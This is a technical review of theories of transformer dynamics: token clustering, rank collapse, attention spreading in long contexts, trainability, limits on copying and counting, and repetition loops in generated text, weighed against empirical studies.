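GPT-2 Large also departs from the theory in a way unrelated to the Fiedler value. According to *transformers resist their own architecture*, from about layer seven the tokens outside any cluster receive almost 90% of the attention, although they are only about half of all tokens. The author suspects that a token at a fixed position, such as the first one, absorbs much of it. If so, most attention in this model does not produce the mutual attraction that the theory describes.

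### Why it matters that the energy falls

The theory's most specific prediction is that the interaction energy E rises at every layer. The author computed E at several values of β and counted a fall only when it exceeded 0.1%, to exclude rounding errors. Every trained model had at least one such fall on every prompt and at every β, although according to the first post, E was still higher at the last layer than at the first.

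Untrained ALBERT showed a steady rise at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and falls only at higher β after many iterations. For untrained GPT-2 Large, the first post reports falls on most prompts, while the second reports a steady rise. The first post suggests that falls come from having different weights in each layer, but given these conflicting results, it is unclear whether they come from that or from training.

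The proof that tokens converge to a single cluster depends on E never falling, and E can fall only if some tokens move apart. If E can fall, the tokens might settle into a different arrangement or never settle.

A learned value matrix is enough to cause this. If two tokens are at right angles and β = 1, each gives 73% of its attention weight to itself and 27% to the other. Averaging with these weights leaves the part they share unchanged and shrinks their difference to 46% of its size, so with an identity value matrix the tokens move together. If the value matrix instead triples vectors along the direction in which the tokens differ and leaves the shared direction alone, their difference grows to 139% of its original size, and the tokens move apart until they are opposite.

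The posts suggest that negative or complex eigenvalues of the value matrix, which reverse or rotate vectors, may push tokens apart. They could, but so can unequal stretching, as in this example, where both eigenvalues are positive. The measured falls might also come from the MLP, which the theory omits. The first post identifies the token pairs that contribute most to each fall, but not which part of the layer separated them.

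### Which weights allow an energy at all

The falls in E do not contradict the theorems, which do not cover such weights. E may also be the wrong energy to measure for general weights, since it compares tokens by their plain inner products, while a trained model compares them through its query and key matrices. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, put the learned matrices into the energy's exponential and look for conditions under which this energy always moves in one direction.

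For a single head in continuous time, they prove that it does if the value matrix equals the symmetric part of the query–key product, which gives the same score from token i to token j as from j to i. The product may also have an asymmetric part, but only if that part has no effect on any combination of the prompt's starting vectors. With several heads, each must meet this condition and work in directions at right angles to those the other heads use. The proof for several heads also drops the restriction to the sphere. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other weights might have an energy of some other form. However, there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce weights that meet these conditions.

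Tokens can have a valid energy without attracting each other. If the query–key product and the value matrix are both minus the identity, a single head meets the conditions for a valid energy, but as that energy rises, the tokens move toward arrangements in which they point in opposite directions. The LessWrong tests therefore rule out the simplest version of the theory for these models, in which every pair of tokens attracts. They do not show whether a different energy rises steadily in any of the models.

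It is also unclear what a rise or fall in interaction energy would mean for the text a model writes. *yet another training metric* (2025), a blog post about measuring this energy during training, points out that there is no obvious reason to want it high or low. Its author also thinks the theory has produced little empirical insight, because the main results assume away much of what people believe makes transformers work, including changing weights and a non-identity value matrix.

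The LessWrong results are description by the grades set out earlier. The author measured vectors inside the models and recorded nothing about their output, and says so in an early draft. The author's closest statement about text is a remark in the follow-up that a fully collapsed ALBERT could produce only a token or two, over and over. This is a reasonable deduction, since the model would have nearly the same vector at every position, but the author did not test it, and it concerns a model running well past its trained depth.

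### What sets the speed of collapse

The first post also claims to refute the prediction that models with more dimensions collapse faster, which its author draws from a convergence theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues. ALBERT-base had collapsed by about 24 iterations, while ALBERT-xlarge, with more than twice as many dimensions, had not collapsed by 48.

The models do differ, but the theorem doesn't predict the opposite difference. It requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, which both models have on every prompt. The rate it guarantees depends only on the number of tokens and β.

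The author explains the difference by the spectral radius of the value matrix, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It averages 3.21 in GPT-2 Medium, which clusters heavily, and 1.38 in GPT-2 Large, which does not. For ALBERT-xlarge it is 1.278. This pattern is suggestive, but the spectral radius can change without changing what the model computes. In real attention layers, an output matrix follows the value matrix, so doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix would double the spectral radius and leave every result the same.

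The author acknowledges the omission and plans to analyse the product of the two matrices instead. The post also makes an arithmetic error when it estimates that ALBERT-xlarge needs about 75 iterations to collapse. It uses log(0.9)/log(1.278), which equals about −0.4.

A simpler comparison does support the idea that the weights matter. Trained and untrained ALBERT-base have the same number of dimensions, but the trained model collapses by about iteration 24 and the untrained model by about iteration 3. Which property of the weights makes the difference is still unknown.

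### Stability without an energy

Even if trained attention has no energy function, its stability can be studied through the Jacobian, which describes how one step stretches or shrinks small disturbances. Tomihari and Karakida apply it to recurrent attention, which uses the same layer repeatedly, as ALBERT does. Their proposed version adds the original input again at every step and normalizes after each update.

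They prove that the most a step can stretch a disturbance is

(g/R) · (1 + ηA)

Here g is the largest of normalization's learned scaling factors, R is a lower bound on the length of the token vectors just before normalization, η is the step size, and A is the most attention alone can stretch a disturbance. With g = 1, R = 10, η = 1 and A = 4, for example, the limit is 0.5, so every disturbance shrinks by at least half. A larger R makes the system more stable because dividing a long vector by its length also divides any error in it.

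The known upper bound on A grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises it about tenfold. Tomihari and Karakida measured untrained attention with normalization and found that the stretching stayed about the same as the number of tokens grew, so the bound is much too pessimistic. They also found that normalization suppresses the Jacobian's complex eigenvalues, which correspond to oscillation. A system that always climbs an energy cannot oscillate, so an analysis based only on energy would miss oscillation.

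The maximum Lyapunov exponent measures this stretching over many steps, as the average logarithmic rate at which nearby states separate. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, a tiny difference grows about 2.7-fold every ten steps, and with −0.1 it shrinks by the same factor. Tomihari and Karakida found that the best-performing models had exponents close to zero, at the boundary between settling down and becoming unstable. A model that quickly settled into an isolated fixed point would have a clearly negative exponent, so these networks do not seem to perform well by settling that way. Tomihari and Karakida also improved performance by penalizing large attention weights during training.

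Unlike the LessWrong measurements, these results connect the dynamics to how well a model does its task. But the networks are looped and differ considerably from GPT-type models, which have separate weights in each layer. And the exponent helps distinguish better models from worse ones, which is a different problem from predicting which prompts a given model will get wrong.

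## Loss of distinctions with depth and context length

Transformers use skip connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream. Without them, attention would erase the differences between tokens within a few layers. In a long prompt, attention can blur tokens even within a single layer. This blurring led to the theory's closest thing to a prediction about text, that language models must fail to copy or count long, repetitive inputs.

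### Attention without skip connections

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without skip connections or MLPs. They split the token vectors into a part shared by all tokens and a remainder that differs between tokens. They proved that if the remainder has size r before a single-head layer, its size afterwards is at most c·r³, where c depends on the weights.

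The cube arises because the remainder enters attention three times, twice through the scores and once through the vectors being averaged. Softmax gives the same weights when all of a token's scores rise by the same amount, so two tokens can attend differently only through score terms that contain the remainder in both the query and the key. If the remainder is small, all tokens have almost the same attention weights and receive almost the same average. Their outputs differ by roughly the differences in weights, of order r², times the differences among the averaged vectors, of order r.

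With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. With c = 1 and r = 2, it grows to 8 and then 512, so the bound guarantees collapse only when the starting remainder is small enough. In experiments, collapse was much more common than the bound guarantees. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran the models on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly, before and after training.

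To explain why skip connections help, Dong and colleagues write the network's output as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the attention heads or bypasses the layer. One path bypasses every layer and delivers the original vectors unchanged, so the differences between tokens survive unless the other paths cancel them. Dong and colleagues prove only that there are infinitely many choices of weights for which these differences never shrink. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so that attention does nothing. They left a useful lower bound for realistic weights as an open problem. The clustering theorems show why such a bound is hard to get, since the particle model has skip connections and its tokens still eventually converge.

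Dong and colleagues also trained small networks on three tasks, including sorting letters, and tested groups of paths separately. Paths through a single attention layer did much better than chance, while long paths did barely better. These networks apparently worked like a collection of shallow ones, with much of their depth unused.

MLPs can slow the collapse because they can stretch the differences between tokens. The bound multiplies c by the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch a difference. But in the three trained models, the MLPs did not visibly slow the collapse once the skip connections were gone. Dong and colleagues suspect this was because the MLPs' inputs were then very unlike those they were trained on.

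### What masks and normalization change

Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalization plays no role, because they thought its rescaling could be absorbed into the value matrix. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this is impossible, since normalization multiplies each token's vector by its own factor while the value matrix treats all tokens alike.

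Their simplest counterexample has two tokens with two-dimensional vectors and a causal mask. The second token gives half its attention to itself and half to the first. Suppose the value matrix sends (a, b) to (a, b + 2a). The first token starts at (0, 1) and stays there, and the second starts at (−0.5, −0.87). Their average is (−0.25, 0.07), which the value matrix sends to (−0.25, −0.43). This vector has the second token's original direction but half its length, so normalization returns the token to where it started. Without normalization, the second token would remain short, the first would dominate the next average, and the two would merge.

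Wu and colleagues extend this to any number of tokens. With suitable weights, a masked network with normalization has stationary arrangements of every rank from one to full, and a set of inputs with positive volume never collapses. But the tokens still converge to one point, even with normalization, if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and no two tokens start more than a right angle apart. This theorem allows different query and key matrices in every layer, so collapse does not require the identical layers that most of the clustering theorems assume.

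The attention mask affects how quickly token representations collapse toward one another. Suppose that every attention weight the mask permits is at least ε, and that some token can influence all the others within r layers. For attention without normalization, the bound on the remaining differences between tokens is then multiplied by (1 − εʳ)^(1/r) per layer. With ε = 0.1, the bound shrinks by 10% per layer for r = 1 and by about 0.5% for r = 2. A causal mask has r = 1 because every token can attend directly to the first. A sliding window, which limits each token to its neighbours, has a much larger r. A slowly shrinking bound does not prove that the tokens collapse slowly, but local masks did slow the collapse in experiments with BERT's attention layers.

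Wu and colleagues then ran complete trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens. The token vectors kept full rank through every layer, while their average cosine similarity rose. As in the LessWrong tests, the trained models did not collapse completely at their normal depth. Rank collapse therefore explains well why transformers need their other components, but not how a working model behaves.

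### Why attention spreads out in long prompts

All these results hold the number of tokens fixed and add layers. Now suppose instead that there is one layer and the prompt gets longer. One position is relevant and has a score of 1, and the other n − 1 positions have a score of 0. The relevant position gets a weight of

exp(β) / (exp(β) + n − 1)

With β = 10, the relevant token gets 99.6% of the attention weight in a context of 100 tokens, 18% in 100,000 and 2% in a million. Each irrelevant token gets very little weight, but in a context of a million tokens they get nearly all of it together.

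For the relevant position to keep half the weight, exp(β) must equal n − 1, so β must grow like log n. If the other tokens score ρ instead of 0, the competition is between exp(β) and about n·exp(βρ), and the two are equal when

β = log n / (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is about 14 for 1,000 tokens and 28 for a million.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) formalized this comparison as a theorem in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*. They use the equal-angle case from the clustering theory, where every pair of distinct tokens has the same inner product ρ, so each token matches itself best. The table gives the inner product after one layer in the limit of many tokens, starting from ρ = 0.5. In the last column, the skip connection adds the original vector with length one.

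| β compared with the threshold | No skip connection | With skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 1 | 0.8 |
| At the threshold | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Above | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Below the threshold, every token receives nearly the same average, so without a skip connection the tokens collapse in a single step. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and no information passes between tokens. A useful layer has to avoid both outcomes. When the inner products vary, there are two thresholds, and under further assumptions attention goes to a small group of the most relevant tokens in the range between them.

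The transition would be less sharp in practice than in the limit. At 90% of the threshold, the other tokens' combined weight exceeds the token's own by a factor of n^0.1, where n is the number of tokens. For 100,000 tokens, that is only about 3.2. Chen and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated tokens passing through one attention layer without skip connections or MLPs, not on a trained model. The boundary appeared where they expected and became sharper in higher dimensions.

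### YaRN, Qwen and the other scaling laws

Engineers were already increasing β with context length. YaRN, a method for extending the context of a trained model, and Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, both did so in 2023. Chen and colleagues present their theorem as a justification of this practice, which the theorem did not predict.

The justification also fits Qwen better than YaRN. The paper's comparison lists the scaling as log n for Qwen and two later methods, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, but as (log n)² for YaRN. In the paper's model, any scaling that grows faster than log n eventually exceeds the threshold and stops the tokens from interacting. A small constant in front of (log n)² could postpone this beyond any practical context length, but the theorem doesn't determine that constant.

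The log n law also assumes that the best match's score stays ahead of the others by a fixed margin, however many competitors there are. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the keys at random from a sphere and keeps the query fixed. As the number of keys grows, some fall closer to the query, and the margin between the best and second-best scores shrinks.

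Softmax gives comparable weight only to keys whose scores are within about 1/β of each other. On a sphere in d dimensions, the keys whose scores are within 1/β of a perfect match lie in a cap around the query with a radius of about 1/√β. The expected number of keys in the cap is proportional to n·β^(−(d−1)/2), and setting this to one gives a critical β of n^(2/(d−1)). At that scale, a few of the nearest keys share most of the weight, in random proportions. If β is much larger, the nearest key gets nearly all the weight, and if β is much smaller, the weight spreads over a number of keys that grows with n.

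A third law, √(log n), arises if the scores are Gaussian random numbers. The laws differ greatly in how much β should grow when a prompt goes from 1,000 tokens to a million:

| Assumption about the scores | Critical β | Growth in β |
|---|---|---|
| Best match ahead by a fixed margin | log n | 2 times |
| Gaussian random scores | √(log n) | 1.4 times |
| Keys evenly spread on a sphere in 3 dimensions | n | 1,000 times |
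| Keys evenly spread on a sphere in 65 dimensions | n^(1/32) | 1.24 times |

Bruno and colleagues argue that these laws do not contradict one another, because they describe different arrangements of scores. This is fair, but it means we must measure how a particular model's scores are distributed before we can use the theory to choose a scaling for it.

### Predicting which networks can be trained

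The same threshold matters for training, which adjusts a network's weights using gradients that travel backward through the layers. Chen and colleagues proved that in the equal-angle case, as n grows, the gradient through the attention part vanishes below the threshold and survives above it. Below the threshold, attention therefore removes both the differences between tokens and the gradient that training would use to correct this.

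This connection between signals and training predates the transformer. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, a 2016 paper on networks with random weights, distinguishes an ordered phase, in which nearby inputs converge from layer to layer, from a chaotic phase, in which they separate. The Lyapunov exponent is zero at the boundary between the phases. Over 100 layers, a stretching factor of 0.9 per layer shrinks a difference to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000 times. According to *Chaos in reason*, later work found that networks were trainable only near this boundary, and that skip connections relax this requirement by replacing exponential growth or decay with much slower growth or decay.

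Cowsik and co-authors (2024) applied this approach to transformers. According to Chen and colleagues, they followed tokens in the equal-angle arrangement through layers with random query and key matrices to find suitable settings for the initial weights. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) develops a similar theory that includes attention, skip connections, normalization and MLPs. If the skip connections are too weak, the tokens collapse. If the initial query and key weights are too large, each token's attention concentrates on too few others, a problem known as entropy collapse. Networks are trainable when the initial weights are small and the skip connections are strong, and the theory gives the minimum skip-connection strength for any given depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) provides related formulas for keeping outputs and gradients close to a standard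 size in very deep models.

The most successful use of the theory so far is calculating from a network's settings, before training, whether it is likely to learn. An engineer can then test the prediction by training the network. This works because the initial weights are random numbers from a known distribution, so an average over that distribution describes almost any such network well. Nobody knows in advance what distribution the weights will have after training. The theory can therefore help an engineer avoid a network that learns nothing, but it doesn't indicate which questions a trained network will get wrong.

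### Nearly identical vectors and wrong answers

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, try to connect the loss of distinctions between vectors to wrong answers. They compare two prompts that are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more, such as a string of n ones and a string of n + 1 ones. They prove that as n grows, the two prompts' vectors at the final position, which determine the next token, become arbitrarily close.

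Attention averages over the whole prompt, so adding one token to a prompt of thousands changes the average very little. In the first layer, the skip connection adds the same vector at the final position of both prompts, because they end in the same token. The two final vectors are therefore nearly equal after that layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two slightly different vectors can be rounded to the same values. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bf16, which can represent numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of about 0.004. Suppose a prompt consists of a 20-token instruction and a string of ones, and the final token attends equally to everything. Going from 50 ones to 51 raises the share of attention on the ones from 0.714 to 0.718, which is about one step. Going from 500 to 501 raises it by only 0.00007,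 a difference that rounding will usually remove. If the final vectors are identical, the model must treat both prompts alike and therefore miscounts at least one of them. The same applies to copying, since the two prompts require copies of different lengths.

Barbero and colleagues looked for this effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. With strings of ones, the difference between the two final vectors approached the limit of numerical precision at a length of around 50. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart, as the theory suggests, because it breaks up the repetition. This comparison measured only the vectors, not whether the commas made Gemma's copies more accurate. The theory also implies that models running at lower precision should fail on shorter inputs, but the paper did not test this.

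The evidence about text comes mainly from Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string was about 300 digits long. It did much better at finding a zero at the start of the string. It also improved considerably when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be a one, or when the string alternated between ones and zeros. On counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, even when the prompt told it to work step by step. It answered 100 far more often than any other number, which suggests that it was estimating rather than counting.

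To explain why the start of the string was easier, Barbero and colleagues count the routes by which a token can influence the final vector. Under a causal mask, information can only stay in place or move to later positions. In a 12-layer network, the last token has one route to the final vector, while a token ten places earlier has 352,716. They derive an upper bound on each token's influence by summing its routes, weighted by attention. The bound treats attention weights as independent of the input, and a token with many routes may still have little influence. Models are often good at retrieving information from the end of a prompt too, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to a preference for recent tokens learned in training. With that addition, the theory can accommodate better retrieval from either the start or the end. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that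 the network has fewer opportunities to refine the vectors of later tokens before it has to use them.

The theorem assumes that information about position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues based this assumption on claims about RoPE, the method most language models use to encode positions, but they acknowledge that later work found exceptions. In simulations with random weights, the vectors converged under all four position encodings they tested.

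The theory only partly predicts where language models fail. The failures were known before the analysis, and the paper presents them as its motivation. The theorem guarantees that some length is too long for the model, but it doesn't specify that length, which depends on the trained weights. Someone could make much the same prediction without the mathematics by guessing that long, repetitive strings are harder than short, varied ones.

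### Copying and counting in 2026

The general expectation that models would keep failing has held up well. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro could copy strings made of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. All three made errors on many strings far shorter than their context limits. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. The models also made errors when turning a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list, a realistic task for a software agent.

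Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had 205 models count identical items. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. From the earliest release year to the latest, the median rose only 1.6-fold, while context windows grew about 80-fold. In 77 models that could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning did not change the median, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Writing down a running total doesn't help much when the items are identical, because the model can't determine which item the total refers to.

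A model with access to a calculator or a programming language could in principle avoid counting, but it would first have to copy the items into the tool call correctly. Dai and Fan asked two models to do this with the sequence, and both began making errors after a few hundred items. Both studies date from mid-2026, so the newest models may do better.

### Whether collapse is the cause

Models may fail where the theory predicts but for a different reason, and Wen and colleagues propose one. Copying a string by position requires a model to look back a distance that depends on the string's length, and RoPE makes this hard to learn. It is easier to find an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and copy whatever came next. This method works for varied text but is ambiguous when the text repeats itself. Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols from short repeated blocks and changed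 some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the blocks were left intact.

This result alone doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since repetition should also bring vectors closer together. Their remedy, which is more informative, gives each token a row and a column number and starts a new row at each line break, so that a symbol and its copy are always in the same column. One-layer networks with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times that length. Qwen3-8B, which has the standard encoding, still failed after extra training on copying. The theorem of Barbero and colleagues doesn't rule out such a solution, because column numbers don't fade with distance. But the remedy shows that the averaging in attention doesn't necessarily make copying fail.

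*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested whether the correct count is still present inside five small models of one to seven billion parameters. When asked how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Yet a linear formula could recover the correct count from the model's vectors at every layer after the first embedding. An MLP at about 87% of the network's depth then replaced the leading candidate with 8, and disabling that MLP changed the answer. Two other models failed in a similar way, and attention showed no sign of collapse in any of the five.

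Adding commas between the words corrected the answer in two of the three failing models. Barbero and colleagues recommend separators because they keep the vectors of long inputs apart, but a list of ten words is too short for collapse to be the problem. An improvement after adding commas is therefore weak evidence of collapse. But Venkatesh's evidence comes only from short lists, with at most 15 words in the tests of the internal count, so it doesn't rule out collapse in longer ones.

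Dai and Fan's results cover longer sequences, and some of them fit poorly with a loss of precision. One leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, although the number of tokens to average over should be about the same. In one test, 32 of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low, so the last digit was still correct. If the model could no longer distinguish n items from n + 1, it should have got the last digit wrong first. But the model reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written reasoning.

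They also examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the count was within a model's capacity, it was readable at every depth they tested, most accurately in the early layers. When the count exceeded that capacity, no layer gave it exactly, so some information seems to disappear. But the early layers still carried a weaker signal that rose with the true count in all six models, while at the last layer the signal fell as the count rose. Averaging over more tokens can explain why the signal weakens, but not why it changes direction between the early layers and the last.

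## Repetition and loops in generated text

A language model generates text by repeatedly applying the same function to its own output, so under greedy decoding the prompt determines the whole continuation. If the model reads only a window of its most recent tokens, it must eventually cycle, because there are finitely many possible windows and once one recurs, the same text follows. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows, so this argument can't explain why small models often start looping within a few dozen tokens.

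### Loops in a chain with one word of memory

The first mathematical theory of repetition came from Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. They approximate a language model by a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let B be the table of probabilities of going from each word to each other word. The diagonal of Bᵏ then gives each word's chance of coming back after k steps. Fu and colleagues estimate how often a loop runs twice in a row and add this up over all loop lengths:

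R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / sᵏ

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and s is the average number of words that can follow a given word. If the starting word soon stops affecting later words and the chain rarely ends, the trace is close to 1 and R is about 1/(s − 1). R is then about 0.1 if 11 words can follow each word, and about 1 if only two can. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible next word, and the sum can then be infinite.

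Fu and colleagues derive upper limits on R. These limits rise when the transition probabilities are very uneven and when some words have a high inflow. A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities of reaching it from every other word. If many words are likely to be followed by the same word, a text is likely to return to that word soon after leaving it. To reduce repetition, Fu and colleagues merge word pairs with a high transition probability, such as "involved in", into single tokens before training.

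Under greedy decoding, 59% of the words in generated text had already appeared shortly before. The share was 25% with ordinary temperature sampling, and the new encoding reduced it to 18%. Human raters noticed little difference between the new encoding and greedy decoding, scoring them 3.40 and 3.34 for repetition. The paper's sample of improved text still repeats an event, with a battalion joining Operation Iraqi Freedom in April, January, March and again April of 1971.

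The theory predicts which words should attract loops, and Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. He gave each of 17 models 96 random pairs of tokens. From each pair, he repeatedly generated the most likely next token, using only the last two tokens as input, and recorded where the path ended. In 12 of the 13 models he could compare, the most common endpoint was among the top 10% of words by inflow, but common words have high inflow anyway. Among words of similar frequency, the endpoint's inflow stood out in only one model, and its median rank was the 32nd percentile. The paths evidently end at common words, whether or not those words have unusual inflow for their frequency.

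Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with longer memory by treating the effect of earlier words as small, independent random changes to B. That assumption fails when a text starts to repeat, because each repetition changes the probabilities in the same direction.

### Why a loop gets harder to leave

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia articles, fed it a sentence repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. After one repetition, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off.

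Small increases in the probability of repeating a phrase can make loops much longer. If a phrase follows itself with probability p, the expected run is 1/(1 − p) copies, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. For a phrase of ten tokens, these correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.999. With a constant p, every run eventually ends, but if the chance of escape starts at one half and halves with each repetition, about 29% of runs never end. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of repetition levels off, so sampling should eventually break a loop, though it may take a long time. Under greedy decoding, a loop can continue at much lower probabilities, since each token only has to be more likely than the alternatives.

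In Xu and colleagues' experiment, repeating a sentence raised its probability faster if the sentence was more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so its output tends to be prone to loops. A sentence's initial probability can be calculated before any repetition occurs. However, Xu and colleagues inserted the repetitions themselves, so their experiment shows how a loop strengthens once it has begun, but it doesn't show which prompts start one.

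They also trained the model on artificially repeated sentences with a penalty that taught it to lower the probability of each further copy. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Such training should not have worked so well if attention made loops unavoidable.

*Capturing AI's Attention* (Huo and Johnson, 2025) offers a physical explanation of self-reinforcement. In its model of a single attention head, each new copy of a token pulls the average of the context toward that token's vector, which makes another copy more likely. The paper illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words, in which the word D soon dominates the output. But D's vector is so long that its inner product with each of the four vectors is larger than any other word's. D would therefore be the most likely next word after any prompt, even without reinforcement, so the example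 doesn't help explain why some prompts cause loops and others don't.

### Removing attention from GPT-2 one layer at a time

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, tested the role of attention in a real model. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and generated 60 tokens by greedy decoding from each of 360 prompts from six families of sentence structure. They then removed attention between tokens in one layer at a time, so that each token in that layer attended only to itself, and generated the texts again. For each version, they compared the length of the first repeating cycle across the 360 texts.

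They also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, using an entropy that is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 1 when the weight is equal across tokens. In GPT-2, this entropy falls with depth and levels off, except at the last layer. Removing attention between tokens had the largest effect in layers with widely spread attention, which are mostly early ones, and often made the model repeat a single token. Removing it in one of the deeper layers with concentrated attention changed the cycles least.

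Entropy also declined with depth in Pythia-160M, which comes from a different developer, and in the three larger GPT-2 models. The link between spread-out attention and a strong effect on the cycles also held across models, though Huo and Johnson describe it as a general tendency.

They conclude that spread-out attention keeps a model from getting stuck on one token by mixing in information from many others. This is plausible. If every layer of GPT-2 attended only to the current token, the next token would depend only on that token and its position, much as in the Markov chain of Fu and colleagues, and greedy decoding would soon loop. Removing one layer's attention brings the model closer to this case. But all later layers depend on the early ones, so removing attention from an early layer should have larger effects whatever its entropy. An obvious baseline would predict a layer's importance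 from its depth alone. The experiment also generates only 60 tokens, so it can detect only short cycles.

The entropy was a property of the layers, and the outcome was a distribution over all 360 prompts, so the experiment didn't forecast which prompts would loop. Huo and Johnson's separate tipping formula, covered in the next section, is meant to forecast individual cases.

### Learned copying and repetitive training data

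A rival account attributes loops to copying, which many attention heads learn to do during training. When the current token has appeared before, such a head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the token that followed it more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls these induction heads. After "the cat sat on the mat", a second "the cat" makes "sat on the mat" more likely. Copying is useful for names and quotations, but it also explains self-reinforcement, because each completed copy adds another example for the head to copy.

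According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), loops form when induction heads, which copy earlier text, dominate the model's output, leaving other heads little influence. Certain MLP neurons then amplify the copying. This account fits some models better than others. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons that respond to repetition were concentrated in some of the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but there was no strong match in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. The survey also cites evidence that copying is only one of two parallel mechanisms that sustain repetition.

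Repetition also depends on the training data. In a 2023 study that Vera Zúñiga summarizes, Li and co-authors trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetitive training text produced more repetitive output, and blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced the repetition. They also found that Fu and colleagues' remedy, merging high-inflow pairs, works because it removes repetition from the data. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that repeated was as effective as merging all of them, but merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs was not.

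The amount of repetition in the training data would thus let someone predict which of two otherwise identical models will loop more. It is not enough to compare different families of models. Vera Zúñiga looked at four small models that had all learned from the same collection of text, the Pile. Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers, while RWKV and Mamba are not:

| Model | Paths that end at the most common endpoint | Paths that end at a token that repeats itself |
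|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV-169M | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | 57% | 0% |

In all four models, about half of the paths converged on one token, but only Pythia kept repeating that token. Vera Zúñiga had said in advance that he would withdraw his claim if Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M fell into the same class. They didn't, and the two families also differed at larger sizes. Something other than the corpus, the size or the use of attention must therefore determine whether the endpoint is a fixed point, but he couldn't identify it.

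This is the clearest example of fixed points and basins in real language models, because the state is just two tokens and the paths are easy to follow. It is also far from ordinary use. When Vera Zúñiga gave the models the last 16 tokens as context, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models, and prepending nine tokens of text could move a model from one class to another. He had not checked whether the models with such endpoints loop more in normal writing.

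### Why reasoning models loop

Loops had become less common in chat models but returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

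All nine models looped at low temperature. DeepSeek trained a family of Qwen models on the output of its larger R1 model, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher.

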